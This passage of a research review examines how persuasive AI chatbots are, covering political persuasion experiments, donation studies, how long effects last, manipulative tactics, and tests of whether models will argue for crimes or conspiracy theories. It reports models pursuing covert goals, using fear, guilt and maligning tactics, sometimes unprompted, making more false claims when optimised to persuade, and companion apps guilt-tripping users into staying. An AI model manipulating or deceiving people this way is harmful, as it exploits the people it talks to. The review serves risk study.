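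There are two good reasons not to rely too heavily on the record of past operations. OpenAI can describe only the operations it finds, and clumsy ones are probably easier to find than skilful ones. The tools are also very new, so propagandists may not be making full use of them yet. NPR reported that one company, which launched in 2025 and runs AI text conversations for campaigns, worked with 10 campaigns that year and was aiming for more than 100 in 2026.

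Experiments may understate what a dishonest operator could do, because research ethics limit how far a model can lie. Linch describes a covert study in which researchers in Zurich had GPT-4o post on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their views. The model posed as a rape victim and a trauma counsellor, among others, and changed more minds than about 98% of the forum's users. When OpenAI had contractors rate similar arguments, the same model beat about 78% of the human ones. The two figures measure different things, so the gap is only weak evidence that experiments understate the threat. The forum's users had also asked to hear opposing arguments, so the study does not answer the argument that attention is scarce.

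Scammers often defraud people through conversation, so a conversational test at least measures the right activity. But most of these experiments are about public policy, and persuading someone to agree with you about tuition fees is very different from persuading them to send you their savings.

### The facts in dispute

The two camps agree that models can persuade people who are willing to talk to them. They disagree, or don't yet know, about the following:

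1. **How much do models add to existing tools?** A model that beats a skilled debater might still do no better than a good one-minute advertisement, which is far easier to show to millions of people.
2. **Do lies and manipulative tactics work as well as honest argument?** If people respond mainly to sound evidence, misuse is harder than the average persuasion score suggests.
3. **How many targets will talk?** Unsolicited political approaches now lead to a long conversation about 1% of the time or less. The sceptics expect this to stay low, while the other side expects people's reliance on AI assistants to make it matter less.
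4. **Does the effect last, and does it survive opposition?** A voter hears from the other side before polling day, and a fraud victim may talk to a relative or a bank before paying.
5. **What was holding bad actors back?** Cheap AI should bring many more scams and campaigns only if the main obstacle was labour, rather than attention, trust or the difficulty of moving stolen money.
6. **Are the failed operations typical?** They may show that AI propaganda does not work, or only that investigators catch the operations that work badly.

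## How persuasive AI models are in controlled experiments

Early persuasion tests that relied mainly on raters' opinions, such as OpenAI's assessment of o1, could not show how persuasive the models were. A rater can admire an argument for a policy and still oppose the policy. Bai, Voelkel and colleagues (2025) explain in *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* that the messages people view positively are often the ones that persuade, but making people view a message more positively does not necessarily change their attitude to the issue.

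Since late 2025, four much larger studies have measured people's views before and after a conversation with a model. All four found that the models shifted those views, but they differ on the size of the effect and partly on its cause.

### Training, instructions and size

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), published in *Science*, covers the widest range of models. The researchers had 19 models argue about 707 British political issues, and collected 76,977 responses from 42,357 people. (Early accounts, including the press release by Hackenburg and Margetts (2025), *Oxford and AISI researchers reveal how conversational AI can change political opinions*, wrongly give 76,977 as the number of people.) The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. In the average condition, they shifted people's views by 9.4 points on a 0–100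 scale, compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

Conversation seems to make AI more persuasive than a written message alone. A 200-word message written by OpenAI's GPT-4.5 shifted people's opinions by 6.9 points, and a conversation with the same model shifted them by 3.6 points more. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025), a smaller study, found that interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. The larger *Science* study is better able to detect a difference of this size.

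Larger models were slightly more persuasive. A tenfold increase in the computing power used for training was associated with a gain of about 1.6 points. Post-training, the further training that shapes how a model behaves, could matter more. Two versions of GPT-4o that were thought to be the same size differed by 3.5 points, apparently because OpenAI had post-trained them differently.

Hackenburg and colleagues then post-trained models specifically to persuade. Their most successful method used a second model, a reward model, trained on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and the reward model selected the one with the highest predicted effect. On open-weight models, this added 2.3 points to a starting effect of 7.3 points. The largest gain from post-training was 51%. A simpler method, training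 the chatbot to imitate the 9,000 most persuasive earlier conversations, added almost nothing.

With a reward model, a version of Meta's Llama small enough to run on a laptop became at least as persuasive as the GPT-4o of August 2024. This is probably the study's most important result for misuse, since a developer can't shut down the account of someone who runs the model on their own computer. The same method added only 0.6 points on average to the leading commercial models, perhaps because their draft replies were too similar for the reward model's choice among them to matter. The method also required tens of thousands of conversations with known results, which most criminals do not have. The UK AI Security Institute withheld most transcripts from the later experiments with debaters and canvassers, partly because others could use them to train persuasive models.

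Changing only a model's instructions made it up to 27% more persuasive. Models told only to be as persuasive as possible shifted people's views by 8.3 points, while those told to focus on facts and evidence shifted them by 10.6. Some strategies that psychologists developed for human persuaders did worse than the basic instruction. These included moral reframing, which presents a policy in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which relies on sympathetic listening and personal stories. People might respond better to these strategies from another person than from a machine.

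### Personalisation adds little

Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI models were only slightly more persuasive when they used personal data to tailor their arguments to each participant, a tactic many people have feared from campaigns since the Cambridge Analytica scandal. They tested three methods: telling the model what the participant thought and why, training models on conversations that included details such as age and party, and training a reward model to choose replies using all of this information. On average, personalisation added 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5, and no method added more than one point in any experiment.

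Some earlier results that look more alarming than this measured other things. Salvi and colleagues' well-known result for GPT-4 compares a model that had personal details with human debaters who did not, so it doesn't separate the effect of the details from the effect of using GPT-4. Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024), in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, relied partly on people's ratings of how persuasive the messages were. The researchers also asked how much of $100 people would give to a politician who used each message, and a fairly large difference in the reader's ideology (one standard deviation) was associated with a difference of only about $2. Argyle and colleagues found that AI messages tailored to the reader were not clearly more persuasive than a generic message.

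Personalisation can help only if different people respond to different arguments. The small effect suggests that an argument that works well on one person tends to work well on others. However, these experiments gave models political and demographic details to use in a policy debate. None of them tested the way a scammer uses personal details, such as naming the victim's bank to pose as one of its employees.

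### More persuasive models were less accurate

Hackenburg and colleagues used an AI model with web search to check 466,769 claims from the conversations. On a sample of claims, its ratings agreed well with professional fact-checkers' ratings (a correlation of 0.84). It rated 81% of the claims as accurate, but accuracy tended to fall as persuasiveness rose. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to focus on facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

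They also estimated the effect of combining the most persuasive model, instructions and training. Such a system would move people 15.9 points, or 26.1 points if they had started out opposed. It would make 22.5 checkable claims per conversation, about seven of them inaccurate (30%), while the average condition produced 5.6 claims, about one of them inaccurate (16%).

The false claims may be a side effect of making so many claims, not what persuades people. David Rand, a senior author of the study, told Scientific American (*AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion*) that a model pushed to supply more evidence than it has "has to start grasping at straws". When the researchers told one model to make things up, it became slightly less accurate but no more persuasive. A model can also become more accurate without becoming less persuasive. Training one to imitate persuasive conversations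 made it about 5 points more accurate and didn't noticeably change how persuasive it was.

### Voters choosing a candidate

Opinions about a famous politician may be harder to shift than opinions about a policy. Hause Lin and colleagues tested whether chatbots could shift opinions about presidential candidates in a study that Rand also helped lead, published in *Nature* in December 2025. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), they randomly assigned 2,306 Americans before the 2024 election to a chatbot that argued for either Donald Trump or Kamala Harris. They instructed the chatbots to be respectful and fact-based, and participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them.

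*AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that likely Trump voters moved 3.9 points towards Harris after about six minutes with the pro-Harris chatbot. Rand told Scientific American that the typical shift was "a couple of percentage points", which was "not a huge effect" but substantially bigger than he would expect from campaign advertisements. The effects were larger among about 1,500 people in Canada and 2,100 in Poland, who talked to chatbots about their countries' 2025 elections. The largest shift was among 500 people who discussed a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelics.

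This pattern suggests that a chatbot has more influence over people who haven't made up their minds. Most Americans had a firm view of Trump by 2024, while few had probably thought much about psychedelics law. The people who knew least about politics were also the easiest to persuade. If this holds generally, someone trying to change votes would have more success in a local referendum or an obscure contest than in a presidential election.

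Referees who reviewed an early draft of *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* for *Nature*, which covered only the American experiments, doubted that the effects were large enough to matter. They objected that a supporter who moves from 100 to 98 on the preference scale has conceded very little, and asked how many people crossed the midpoint. Another referee found the results mildly reassuring, because the chatbots were polite and fairly accurate by the standards of cable news and social media. But in all three countries, the chatbots that supported right-leaning candidates made more false claims than the others, even though the researchers had told them to stick to the facts.

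### Chatbots against campaign advertisements

Rand compared chatbots with advertisements using earlier advertising experiments that other researchers had run on different people. A fairer test assigns people from the same pool to either a chatbot or an advertisement. In 2025, as described earlier, Chen, Kalla and their co-authors found no advantage for a chatbot in such a test. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) repeated the test with newer models and found a clear advantage for the chatbots.

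In August 2025, researchers tested four models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. An advertisement of 30 to 60 seconds raised support for cheaper tuition for undocumented immigrants by 13.5 percentage points, while a chat with a model raised it by 20.3 points on average. All four models raised support more than the advertisement did.

The comparison on the minimum wage is weaker because a technical fault made the advertisement appear as a blank page, so the researchers used a figure from their own earlier study instead. That study measured an effect of 9.7 points, which they adjusted to 5.9 to account for differences between the two studies' participants. The chatbots averaged 13.6 points, which is 7.7 points above the adjusted figure and 3.9 above the unadjusted one.

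A second experiment in November 2025 brought the number of models to seven, but included no advertisement. Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved 18.7% of people to its side, GPT-5 15.6%, Gemini 3 14.7% and Grok 4 11.8%, after subtracting the change in the control group. Chen and colleagues found only one conversation in the experiment in which a model declined to argue its assigned side and discussed both sides instead. Arguing for a policy on immigration or the minimum wage is legitimate, so we can infer little from this about whether models would refuse to run a scam.

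These results weaken one of the sceptics' arguments, that a chatbot is no more persuasive than the advertisements that campaigns already use. But the chatbot's measured advantage is about 4 to 8 points per person, and the median chat lasted seven turns, so advertisements may still be the better choice for a campaign if they can reach many more people.

### Contests with skilled people

Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether a model could out-persuade people who persuade professionally or competitively. They released the paper in June 2026 as *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* and revised it in November as *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. The figures here are from the revision, which covers 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people across four experiments.

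In the first three experiments, AI models and humans argued for positions on British policy, and the people they were trying to persuade did not know whether their partner was human. To make the human side strong, the researchers held a tournament among 1,154 members of the public to find the best persuaders, and offered most groups of human persuaders a top prize of £1,000. The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues and had about eight hours of paid research time. The median canvasser had held 10,000 conversations in their career.

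| Persuaders | Effect compared with neutral chat (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 87 top performers from the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters, after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

No individual clearly beat the AI. In the experiments with debaters and members of the public, the best person's estimated effect was 9.9 points, 4 points below the average for AI. The AI's lead held on all ten issues and was much larger among people who initially opposed the position than among those who already leaned towards it.

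For the coaching, debaters spent two four-hour sessions with a tool that let them argue with the AI, see which of their own past conversations had worked, and read what the AI would have said at any point. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made about 54% more checkable claims, but the improvement in their persuasiveness was too small to distinguish from chance. The AI's lead fell from 6.0 points to 4.1. (The 6.0 compares the debaters only with AI conversations in the same experiment, while the 4.6 in the table uses AI results from all three.)

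Debaters took about 95 seconds to write an average of 54 words, whereas the AI replied almost instantly with 294. The gap in persuasiveness closed when the researchers made the AI wait about as long as a debater and write messages of similar length. The difference between the AI and the coached debaters was then 0.0 points, with a margin of error of less than two points either way.

The AI's advantage therefore seems to come from how much it can write in the time available rather than from better wording. Scammers and propagandists would have no reason to slow the model down, so it would probably keep this advantage where people will read long messages. The advantage would probably be smaller in text messages, where 300 words from a stranger looks odd, and in phone calls, where neither a person nor an AI can say 300 words in a second.

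### Claim density

Hackenburg and colleagues think longer, faster messages work because they contain more claims. They call the number of fact-checkable claims in a conversation its claim density. The AI made about 37 claims per conversation without limits and about 12 when the researchers slowed it down. People who talked to the slowed AI rated its arguments as weaker and felt they had learned less. Their sense of being understood also fell, but only about half as much.

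Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in average persuasive effect, while the number of accurate claims accounted for only 75%. After controlling for the number of claims, the researchers could no longer detect a difference in persuasive effect between AI and human persuaders. The *Science* study had found a similar relationship, in which each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

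An R² of 0.89 across 13 averages is weak evidence about any single conversation, and it does not show that the claims caused the persuasion. The experiment that slowed down the AI is better evidence of cause, but it changed message length, speed and the number of claims together. The researchers also don't know why more claims would help. Each claim may persuade people a little more, or a longer list may be more likely to include the one point a listener cares about. People may also take the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong. If so, the AI's advantage would be closer to manipulation, because listeners would be relying on a mental shortcut instead of weighing the evidence.

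The main evidence against claim density as an explanation for persuasion comes from Chen and colleagues. They told their models to concentrate on information, the instruction that had worked best in the *Science* study, and found no overall benefit. The instruction made Claude and Grok more persuasive, but GPT-5's effect fell from 20.4 points to 11.0. They also had an AI model rate 4,790 conversations for the use of ten strategies. Prominent use of sources and numbers had no detectable association with persuasion. Suggestions for action, such as signing a petition or calling a representative, had the strongest association.

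These findings do not refute the claim-density account, since telling a model to use information is different from counting the claims it makes. The causation could also be reversed in the result for suggested actions, if a model is more likely to suggest calling a representative once the other person has started to agree. But the findings do show that telling a model to use more facts does not reliably make it more persuasive. An evaluator who tests a model with only one set of instructions could badly underestimate how persuasive it can be. For example, testing GPT-5 with only the information prompt would have measured about half of the persuasive effect it could achieve.

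### Donations

In the fourth experiment, participants talked to a canvasser or to Claude Opus 4.6 and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Hackenburg and colleagues hired 18 canvassers from a British firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. The researchers instructed the AI to explain what individual donations achieve.

Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers raised donations by 6.6 points, or 6.6 pence per person. The AI raised them by 21.3 points, 14.7 more than the canvassers. The AI persuaded somewhat more people to give, but most of its advantage came from donors giving larger amounts. The June version described the AI as nearly three times as effective as the canvassers. In the revised figures, the ratio is slightly above three, but it is very uncertain because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly be between 1.5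 and 11.6 points.

Of the four studies, this one is the closest to a scam, because a stranger asked for money in a text conversation and got it. But the charity was real and famous, and the money was a small bonus that participants had just received.

### How long the effects last

In three studies, a similar share of the persuasive effect remained after about a month. In the *Science* study, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. About a third remained in Lin and colleagues' American experiment, according to the referees' reports. The share was similar after five weeks in the 2025 study by Chen, Kalla and their co-authors.

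Hackenburg and colleagues waited much longer. In September 2026, 2,782 people from the three policy experiments rated the issues again, 5 to 10 months after their conversations. Among these people, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. People from the donation experiment received a new £1 bonus about four and a half months after their conversations. By then, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

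The remaining 1.9 points could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4 to 3.3, and the researchers had not preregistered this follow-up. Still, politeness towards the researchers, a common worry about such experiments, does not easily explain an effect that is detectable after several months.

An earlier study, from 2024, suggested that AI could have a more durable effect. Conversations with a chatbot called DebunkBot reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory by 20% on average, and the researchers followed them for two months. *Science* has since attached an expression of concern to the paper because the researchers found inconsistencies in their data, Retraction Watch reports in *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*. The researchers say a reanalysis supports their findings.

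How quickly persuasion fades matters least for scams, because a victim can send the money during the conversation. In an election, most of the effect would probably remain on polling day if a voter talked to a chatbot in the last week of the campaign, but very little would remain if they talked to it the previous winter. Propaganda depends on repetition, and none of these studies tested whether several conversations over months would sustain the effect or whether people would tire of them.

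### What these designs leave out

The sceptics point out that nearly all the participants were paid volunteers, and that few people would give a stranger's political message the 14 minutes that a typical contest over policy lasted. An expert commenting on the *Science* study for Science Media Centre Spain added that asking for consent and briefing people in advance makes the setting less like a real campaign. People who would refuse to take part might be harder to persuade, but nobody can measure this with volunteers alone.

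The participants in these conversations had no rival warning them against the chatbot, whereas voters often would. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) tested such a warning on 2,144 Americans who each held a mistaken belief about economic policy. A short warning that ChatGPT was politically biased against them made it less able to correct the belief. Opponents of a campaign that used AI could try the same attack, but it would also work against a truthful chatbot.

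All the conversations took place in text between strangers, so canvassers who are used to speaking to people had to type instead. Friends, doctors and others whom people already trust may also be more persuasive than any of the experts tested. Romance fraudsters spend weeks building that kind of trust, and a test that ends after one conversation cannot show whether a model builds it better than they do.

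The rules may also have exaggerated the AI's lead over people who run scams and influence operations. To stop human persuaders from using AI, the researchers disabled copying and pasting and did not let them type while waiting for a reply. The persuaders therefore had to write every message from scratch, when the AI's main advantage was how much it could write. Fraudsters and paid propagandists can paste from a script, so the AI's lead over them would probably have been smaller.

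## Whether manipulative tactics make AI more effective

The models in those experiments persuaded people mostly with factual claims, some of them false. Someone misusing a model could also tell it to frighten people, shame them or turn them against those they trust. If such tactics work better than argument, ordinary persuasion scores understate the danger. If they add little, a scammer can do about as well with a model that sounds polite and reasonable, and a safeguard that looks for pressure tactics will miss many harmful conversations.

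The largest test of whether manipulative tactics make AI more effective is Google DeepMind's study of its own Gemini 3 Pro. When Akbulut and colleagues told the model to manipulate people, it used manipulative tactics more than three times as often, but on most measures it was not detectably better at changing what people believed or did.

### How the Google DeepMind study worked

The study consisted of nine experiments, covering public policy, personal finance and health in each of the UK, the US and India. The researchers randomly assigned participants to three groups. The control group read one-sided information cards. The second group talked to Gemini, which had a covert goal, such as turning the participant against a policy, and instructions not to invent facts or deceive. The third group also talked to Gemini, which had the same kind of covert goal but was instructed to use specific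 manipulative tactics. Each conversation had at least five exchanges.

In the policy experiments, participants discussed a national issue, such as police use of live facial recognition or, in India, replacing farm subsidies with cash. Afterwards they could sign a petition and give part of a $3 bonus to a campaign group. In the finance experiments, they divided an imaginary $1,000 between a steady fund and a risky one. They could then ask to speak to a financial adviser and stake a $1 bonus on their choice. In the health experiments, they chose between a stronger supplement and a gentler one, and could ask for a health adviser or give up some of their bonus for a trial supply. The funds, supplements and campaign groups did not exist. Bonuses in the UK and India were in local currency.

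Akbulut and colleagues measured belief change in two ways. People who started opposed to the model's goal counted as changed if they crossed the midpoint of the 0–100 scale. People who were neutral or already agreed counted only if they moved at least half of the remaining distance to the end of the scale, for example from 60 to 80.

The researchers chose eight tactics to track after consulting outside experts:

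- **Appeals to fear:** exaggerating real dangers or inventing new ones.
- **Appeals to guilt:** making someone feel that they have acted badly, or would do so by not acting.
- **Othering and maligning:** attributing bad qualities to an outside group, or unfairly blaming it.
- **Doubt about one's surroundings:** undermining trust in the people and institutions someone relies on, such as the news media.
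- **Doubt about one's own perception:** making someone question their memory or judgement.
- **False promises:** offering a reward that is very unlikely to arrive.
- **Social pressure:** pushing someone to conform to what others do.
- **False urgency or scarcity:** inventing a deadline or a shortage.

A second AI model read every reply in the policy conversations and marked the tactics it found. On clear examples that experts had labelled, this judge was right 95% of the time. On a harder set with many borderline cases, it matched human labels only 57% of the time. The experts barely agreed with the judge on these cases, and agreed even less with ordinary raters. The measured rate of tactic use in either group could therefore be quite inaccurate, but the difference between the two groups is more reliable because the same judge scored both.

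### What the tactics added

In the policy conversations, 30.3% of Gemini's replies contained at least one manipulative tactic when the researchers had asked it to use them, and 8.8% did when Gemini had only a covert goal. Appeals to fear, maligning and appeals to guilt were the most common. A developer therefore can't assume that a model will use manipulative tactics only when asked.

The table shows the share of people in each group who changed or acted, calculated from the study's published counts. The odds ratios compare each AI group with the group that read cards.

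| Outcome | Cards | Goal only | Goal and tactics | Odds ratios (goal only; goal and tactics) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance: switched sides | 35% | 62% | 65% | 3.05; 3.44 |
| Finance: strengthened belief | 17% | 42% | 49% | 3.53; 4.76 |
| Finance: staked bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% | 1.38; 1.52 |
| Finance: asked for adviser | 17% | 19% | 20% | 1.16; 1.20 |
| Policy: switched sides | 31% | 46% | 49% | 1.83; 2.10 |
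| Policy: strengthened belief | 47% | 55% | 56% | 1.39; 1.46 |
| Policy: signed petition | 34% | 39% | 40% | 1.25; 1.34 |
| Policy: donated | 12% | 15% | 15% | 1.25; 1.25 |
| Health: switched sides | 46% | 41% | 55% | 0.79; 1.42 |
| Health: strengthened belief | 58% | 50% | 59% | 0.73; 1.04 |
| Health: paid for trial | 10% | 10% | 11% | 1.02; 1.16 |
| Health: asked for adviser | 20% | 21% | 21% | 1.05; 1.07 |

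The largest odds ratio, 4.76, reflects that 49% of these people strengthened their belief, compared with 17% of card readers. They were therefore about three times as likely to do so, but most of that increase also appeared without the tactics.

Only three of the twelve outcomes differed between the two AI groups by more than chance could easily explain. These were strengthened belief in finance and both kinds of belief change in health, and all three were more common with the tactics. The tactics may also have had a modest effect on the other nine outcomes, since the share was at least slightly higher with tactics on every outcome and the experiments were too small to rule out such an effect. By a rough calculation from the published counts, the true effect of the tactics on switching sides over policy could be anywhere from a decrease of 2 or 3 percentage points to an increase of nearly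 10.

The judge also counted manipulative tactics only in the policy conversations, where none of the four outcomes clearly differed. All three clear differences were in finance and health. So the finding that more manipulation did not bring more success comes from policy alone, where guilt and false promises are perhaps least useful.

The comparison is also flawed because only the goal-only model had instructions not to deceive, so any difference between the AI groups could come from this rule as well as from the tactics. In health, the goal-only model did worse than the cards at strengthening beliefs. Participants rated it 2.8 out of 5 for being knowledgeable, compared with 3.3 for the model using tactics. Akbulut and colleagues suspect that Gemini's safeguards on health made it stick closely to the information it was given, which made the conversation dull. The instruction to manipulate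 may have helped partly by making the chatbot livelier.

A similar problem affected an earlier safety report on Gemini 3 Pro, in which Google DeepMind reported that the model manipulated more often than its predecessor but found no evidence that it was more effective. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, point out that the estimated odds of belief change had roughly doubled, but the error bars were too wide to establish a difference. They think the most likely explanation is that the new model was more effective too. A small study can make a model look safer than it is, which matters because the company now has a capability threshold for harmful manipulation.

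### Differences between subjects and countries

Compared with the cards, the AI had its largest effects in finance and its smallest in health, partly because the cards were not equally persuasive. The health cards looked like customer reviews ("Out cold in 15 minutes!"), and 58% of their readers strengthened their belief. The finance cards looked like analysts' opinions, and only 17% of their readers did. Among people who talked to the model using manipulative tactics, strengthening was least common in finance (49%) and most common in health (59%). The cards don't fully explain the pattern, though, because finance still had the highest rate of switching sides.

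The finance results are the most relevant to scams. Participants rated whether the chatbot's main priority was to help them make the best decision for themselves. The average was 3.8 out of 5 whether or not it used the tactics, which is worrying because the chatbot was covertly steering them both times. But the stakes were tiny, and neither fund was a plainly bad choice, whereas a real fraud could leave the victim with nothing.

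Results in India differed from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, while the UK and the US differed from each other in 5 of 12. Indian participants were more likely to act in the policy and health experiments, despite being less likely to strengthen their beliefs. These comparisons combine all three groups, including the people who read cards, so they do not show that AI manipulation works better on Indians. Indian participants may have responded differently to the cards, the topics or the size of the bonus. Still, a developer who tests only in the UK and the US has little basis for predicting results in India.

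### Which tactics went with more change

Akbulut and colleagues also checked whether people changed more in conversations that contained a particular tactic. People changed less in conversations that appealed to fear or guilt, and more in those that maligned others or sowed doubt about the person's surroundings. King thinks this suggests that some tactics may be more likely to lead to harmful outcomes, but says more research is needed.

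The caution is justified because the model chose when to use each tactic. It may have used fear when someone was already resisting, so fear would be associated with less change even if it helped. It may also have maligned others more on topics with an obvious villain, which may have been easier to argue. The researchers tested many correlations without adjusting for how many they tested, and had to revise the results after finding an error in their data filtering. Randomly assigning one tactic at a time would be a much better test.

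*The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) also found no correlation between scores for manipulation in a conversation and how far people's beliefs moved. In the study, 1,035 people in the US and UK asked GPT-4o for everyday advice, on matters such as loneliness or whether to start investing. In some conversations the model had a hidden aim, such as making the person depend on it or spend money. The researchers scored the transcripts with four existing methods for detecting manipulation, and the result was the same for all four. However, they measured only the size of the belief change, not its direction. Someone whom a tactic drove away from the model's goal counted the same as someone it won over, which could hide a real effect.

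### Hidden goals and visible pressure

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, made a cleaner comparison, though with only 233 people. In imaginary scenarios, participants ranked four options, one good for them and three harmful, such as paying for a product that did not exist. They then talked to a neutral assistant, one with a hidden goal, or one with a hidden goal and a list of psychological tactics.

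In financial scenarios, about 60% of choices shifted to a harmful option with either manipulative assistant, compared with 36% or 28% with the neutral assistant (the paper gives both figures). In emotional scenarios, such as handling a conflict, about 42% shifted with either manipulative assistant and 13% with the neutral one. So the hidden goal led to more harmful choices, and the tactics made no visible difference to what people chose. On a finer measure, how highly people rated each option, the tactics seemed to make the assistant more effective in financial scenarios and less effective in emotional ones.

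People were also more likely to voice suspicion when the assistant used these tactics. In financial scenarios, 29% of people whose assistant used them mentioned signs of an ulterior motive without being asked, compared with 13% of those whose assistant had only a hidden goal. Each group had about 40 people, so these percentages are rough, but it makes sense that pressure would make people suspicious.

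If people resist manipulation once they notice it, pointing it out should protect them. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 488 people who sought advice from a model with a harmful hidden objective. Some used a chat window that labelled manipulative messages, explained the tactics and revealed the motive behind them. Their beliefs shifted 78% less towards the model's goal. Because the window exposed both the tactics and the motive, it is unclear from this experiment which warning mattered more. In an earlier trial with 12 people, the chatbot was so pushy that participants often saw through it on their own, and the researchers had to make it subtler.

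The best counterexample comes from companion apps, which offer users an AI friend or partner. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) had GPT-4o play a user and say goodbye to popular apps 1,200 times. In 37% of cases the app answered with a manipulative message, such as one that guilt-tripped the user for leaving or hinted at a secret. In experiments with 3,300 American adults, such messages increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times.

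This is consistent with the Google DeepMind results, because people can continue a conversation without changing their minds. The messages kept people talking by making them curious or angry, and many of those who stayed may have been arguing. The messages also made people more inclined to abandon the app and criticise it to others. That would worry a company but not a scammer, who needs the victim for only a few hours or weeks. Manipulative tactics might therefore help a scammer most by keeping the victim talking, even if they do little to make the story more convincing.

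Researchers have barely tested false urgency, which is central to many scams. It appeared in only 3% of the tactic-using assistant's replies in Sabour and colleagues' financial scenarios, and there is little reason to invent a deadline in a debate about rail funding. Without a proper test, it would be rash to assume that false urgency adds as little as guilt seems to.

### Whether models will attempt harmful persuasion

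The research organisation FAR.AI tests whether models will try to persuade people of things that no developer would want them to promote. *It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, which uses 600 statements, 100 in each of six categories, ranging from harmless opinions to conspiracy theories and serious crimes. The researchers ask the model under test to persuade a second model, which plays a user who starts out disagreeing. A third model then decides whether each message is an attempt to persuade. It agreed with human raters 84% of the time overall and 77% of the time on the serious crimes.

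Many models that refused to help with a crime would still encourage someone to commit it. GPT-4o refused all 100 requests for direct help with serious crimes, but attempted persuasion on 59 of the same 100 topics. *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) reports that after FAR.AI shared its results with Google, the rate at which Gemini 2.5 attempted persuasion on extreme topics fell by more than 50 percentage points in a later version.

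FAR.AI repeated the test on newer models in February 2026. The table shows how often each developer's models attempted persuasion on the serious crimes.

| Developer | Tested in 2025 | Tested in early 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o: about 60% | GPT-5.1: near zero |
| Anthropic | Claude 4 Opus: about 30% | Claude Opus 4.5: near zero |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro: about 35% | Gemini 3 Pro: about 90% on its low reasoning setting, 25% on high |

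Some OpenAI models, such as o3, already refused almost everything in 2025, so the company's improvement was less sudden than the table suggests. Gemini's rate rose and fell between releases with no clear trend. Gemini 3 Pro still attempted to persuade 75% of the time after the researchers removed two sentences from the request, one describing the exercise as research and the other urging the model to persuade as if its life depended on it, so the wording of the request does not explain its high rate.

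These results show that a developer can get the rate close to zero, and that the rate can rise again in a later model. They are not a current ranking, because all three companies have since released newer models.

The results on conspiracy theories are more relevant to propaganda than those on crime, and they are less encouraging. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 refused to argue for conspiracy theories only about 15–20% of the time. Refusals on serious crimes are also weak evidence that a model would refuse to help with scams, since a scammer can ask for a friendly message from a bank without mentioning theft. Users can sometimes remove a model's safeguards, so a low rate of compliance applies only to the model as its developer supplies it.

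### Why simulated targets cannot show that anyone was moved

FAR.AI designed its test not to measure whether the simulated user changes its mind. A model playing a sceptical user can write that it now feels 70% convinced, but it had no belief to begin with. Some other tests count such answers as evidence of persuasion. In OpenAI's MakeMePay test, one model tries to get another to donate money, although neither model has any.

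Models are also only moderately good at predicting how real people will react. When Shen and colleagues asked leading models to predict how far each person's belief had moved, their predictions had a correlation of about 0.3 to 0.5 with the actual change. Even at 0.5, the predictions account for only a quarter of the variation between people. Some models consistently overestimated or underestimated the change.

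A simulated user can even distort the measurement of propensity. When Akbulut and colleagues replaced the participants with simulated ones, the share of Gemini's replies containing manipulative tactics rose from 30.3% to 64.5% when Gemini was told to use them, and from 8.8% to 22.3% when it wasn't. They think real and simulated people behave differently enough in conversation to change what the model does.

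Static benchmarks score a model's answers to fixed prompts, with no target for it to manipulate. DarkBench tests for flattery and attempts to keep the user talking, and other datasets use film dialogue to test whether a model can recognise manipulation. These benchmarks are cheap to run and repeatable, so they are useful for comparing versions of a model. But a model can score badly on them for making clumsy threats that would not fool anyone.

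Simulations are still the only acceptable way to run some tests, because no ethics board would let researchers test whether a model can recruit volunteers into a terrorist group. On the most dangerous topics, researchers can measure whether a model will try to persuade people, but they have to estimate how likely it is to succeed from experiments on safer subjects like rail funding and sleeping tablets.

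## Whether laboratory effects survive in ordinary use

In nearly all the experiments with real people, the researchers arranged the conversation. Outside a study, a persuader must first get people to talk, and the little evidence on how often that works suggests that the effects are much smaller in ordinary use.

### Receiving and accepting a message

In John Zaller's two-step account, a message persuades people when they receive it and then accept it. On that account, its effect on a whole population is the share of people who receive it multiplied by its average effect on them. If a message reaches 10% of voters and raises support among them by 20 percentage points, support in the electorate rises by 2 points.

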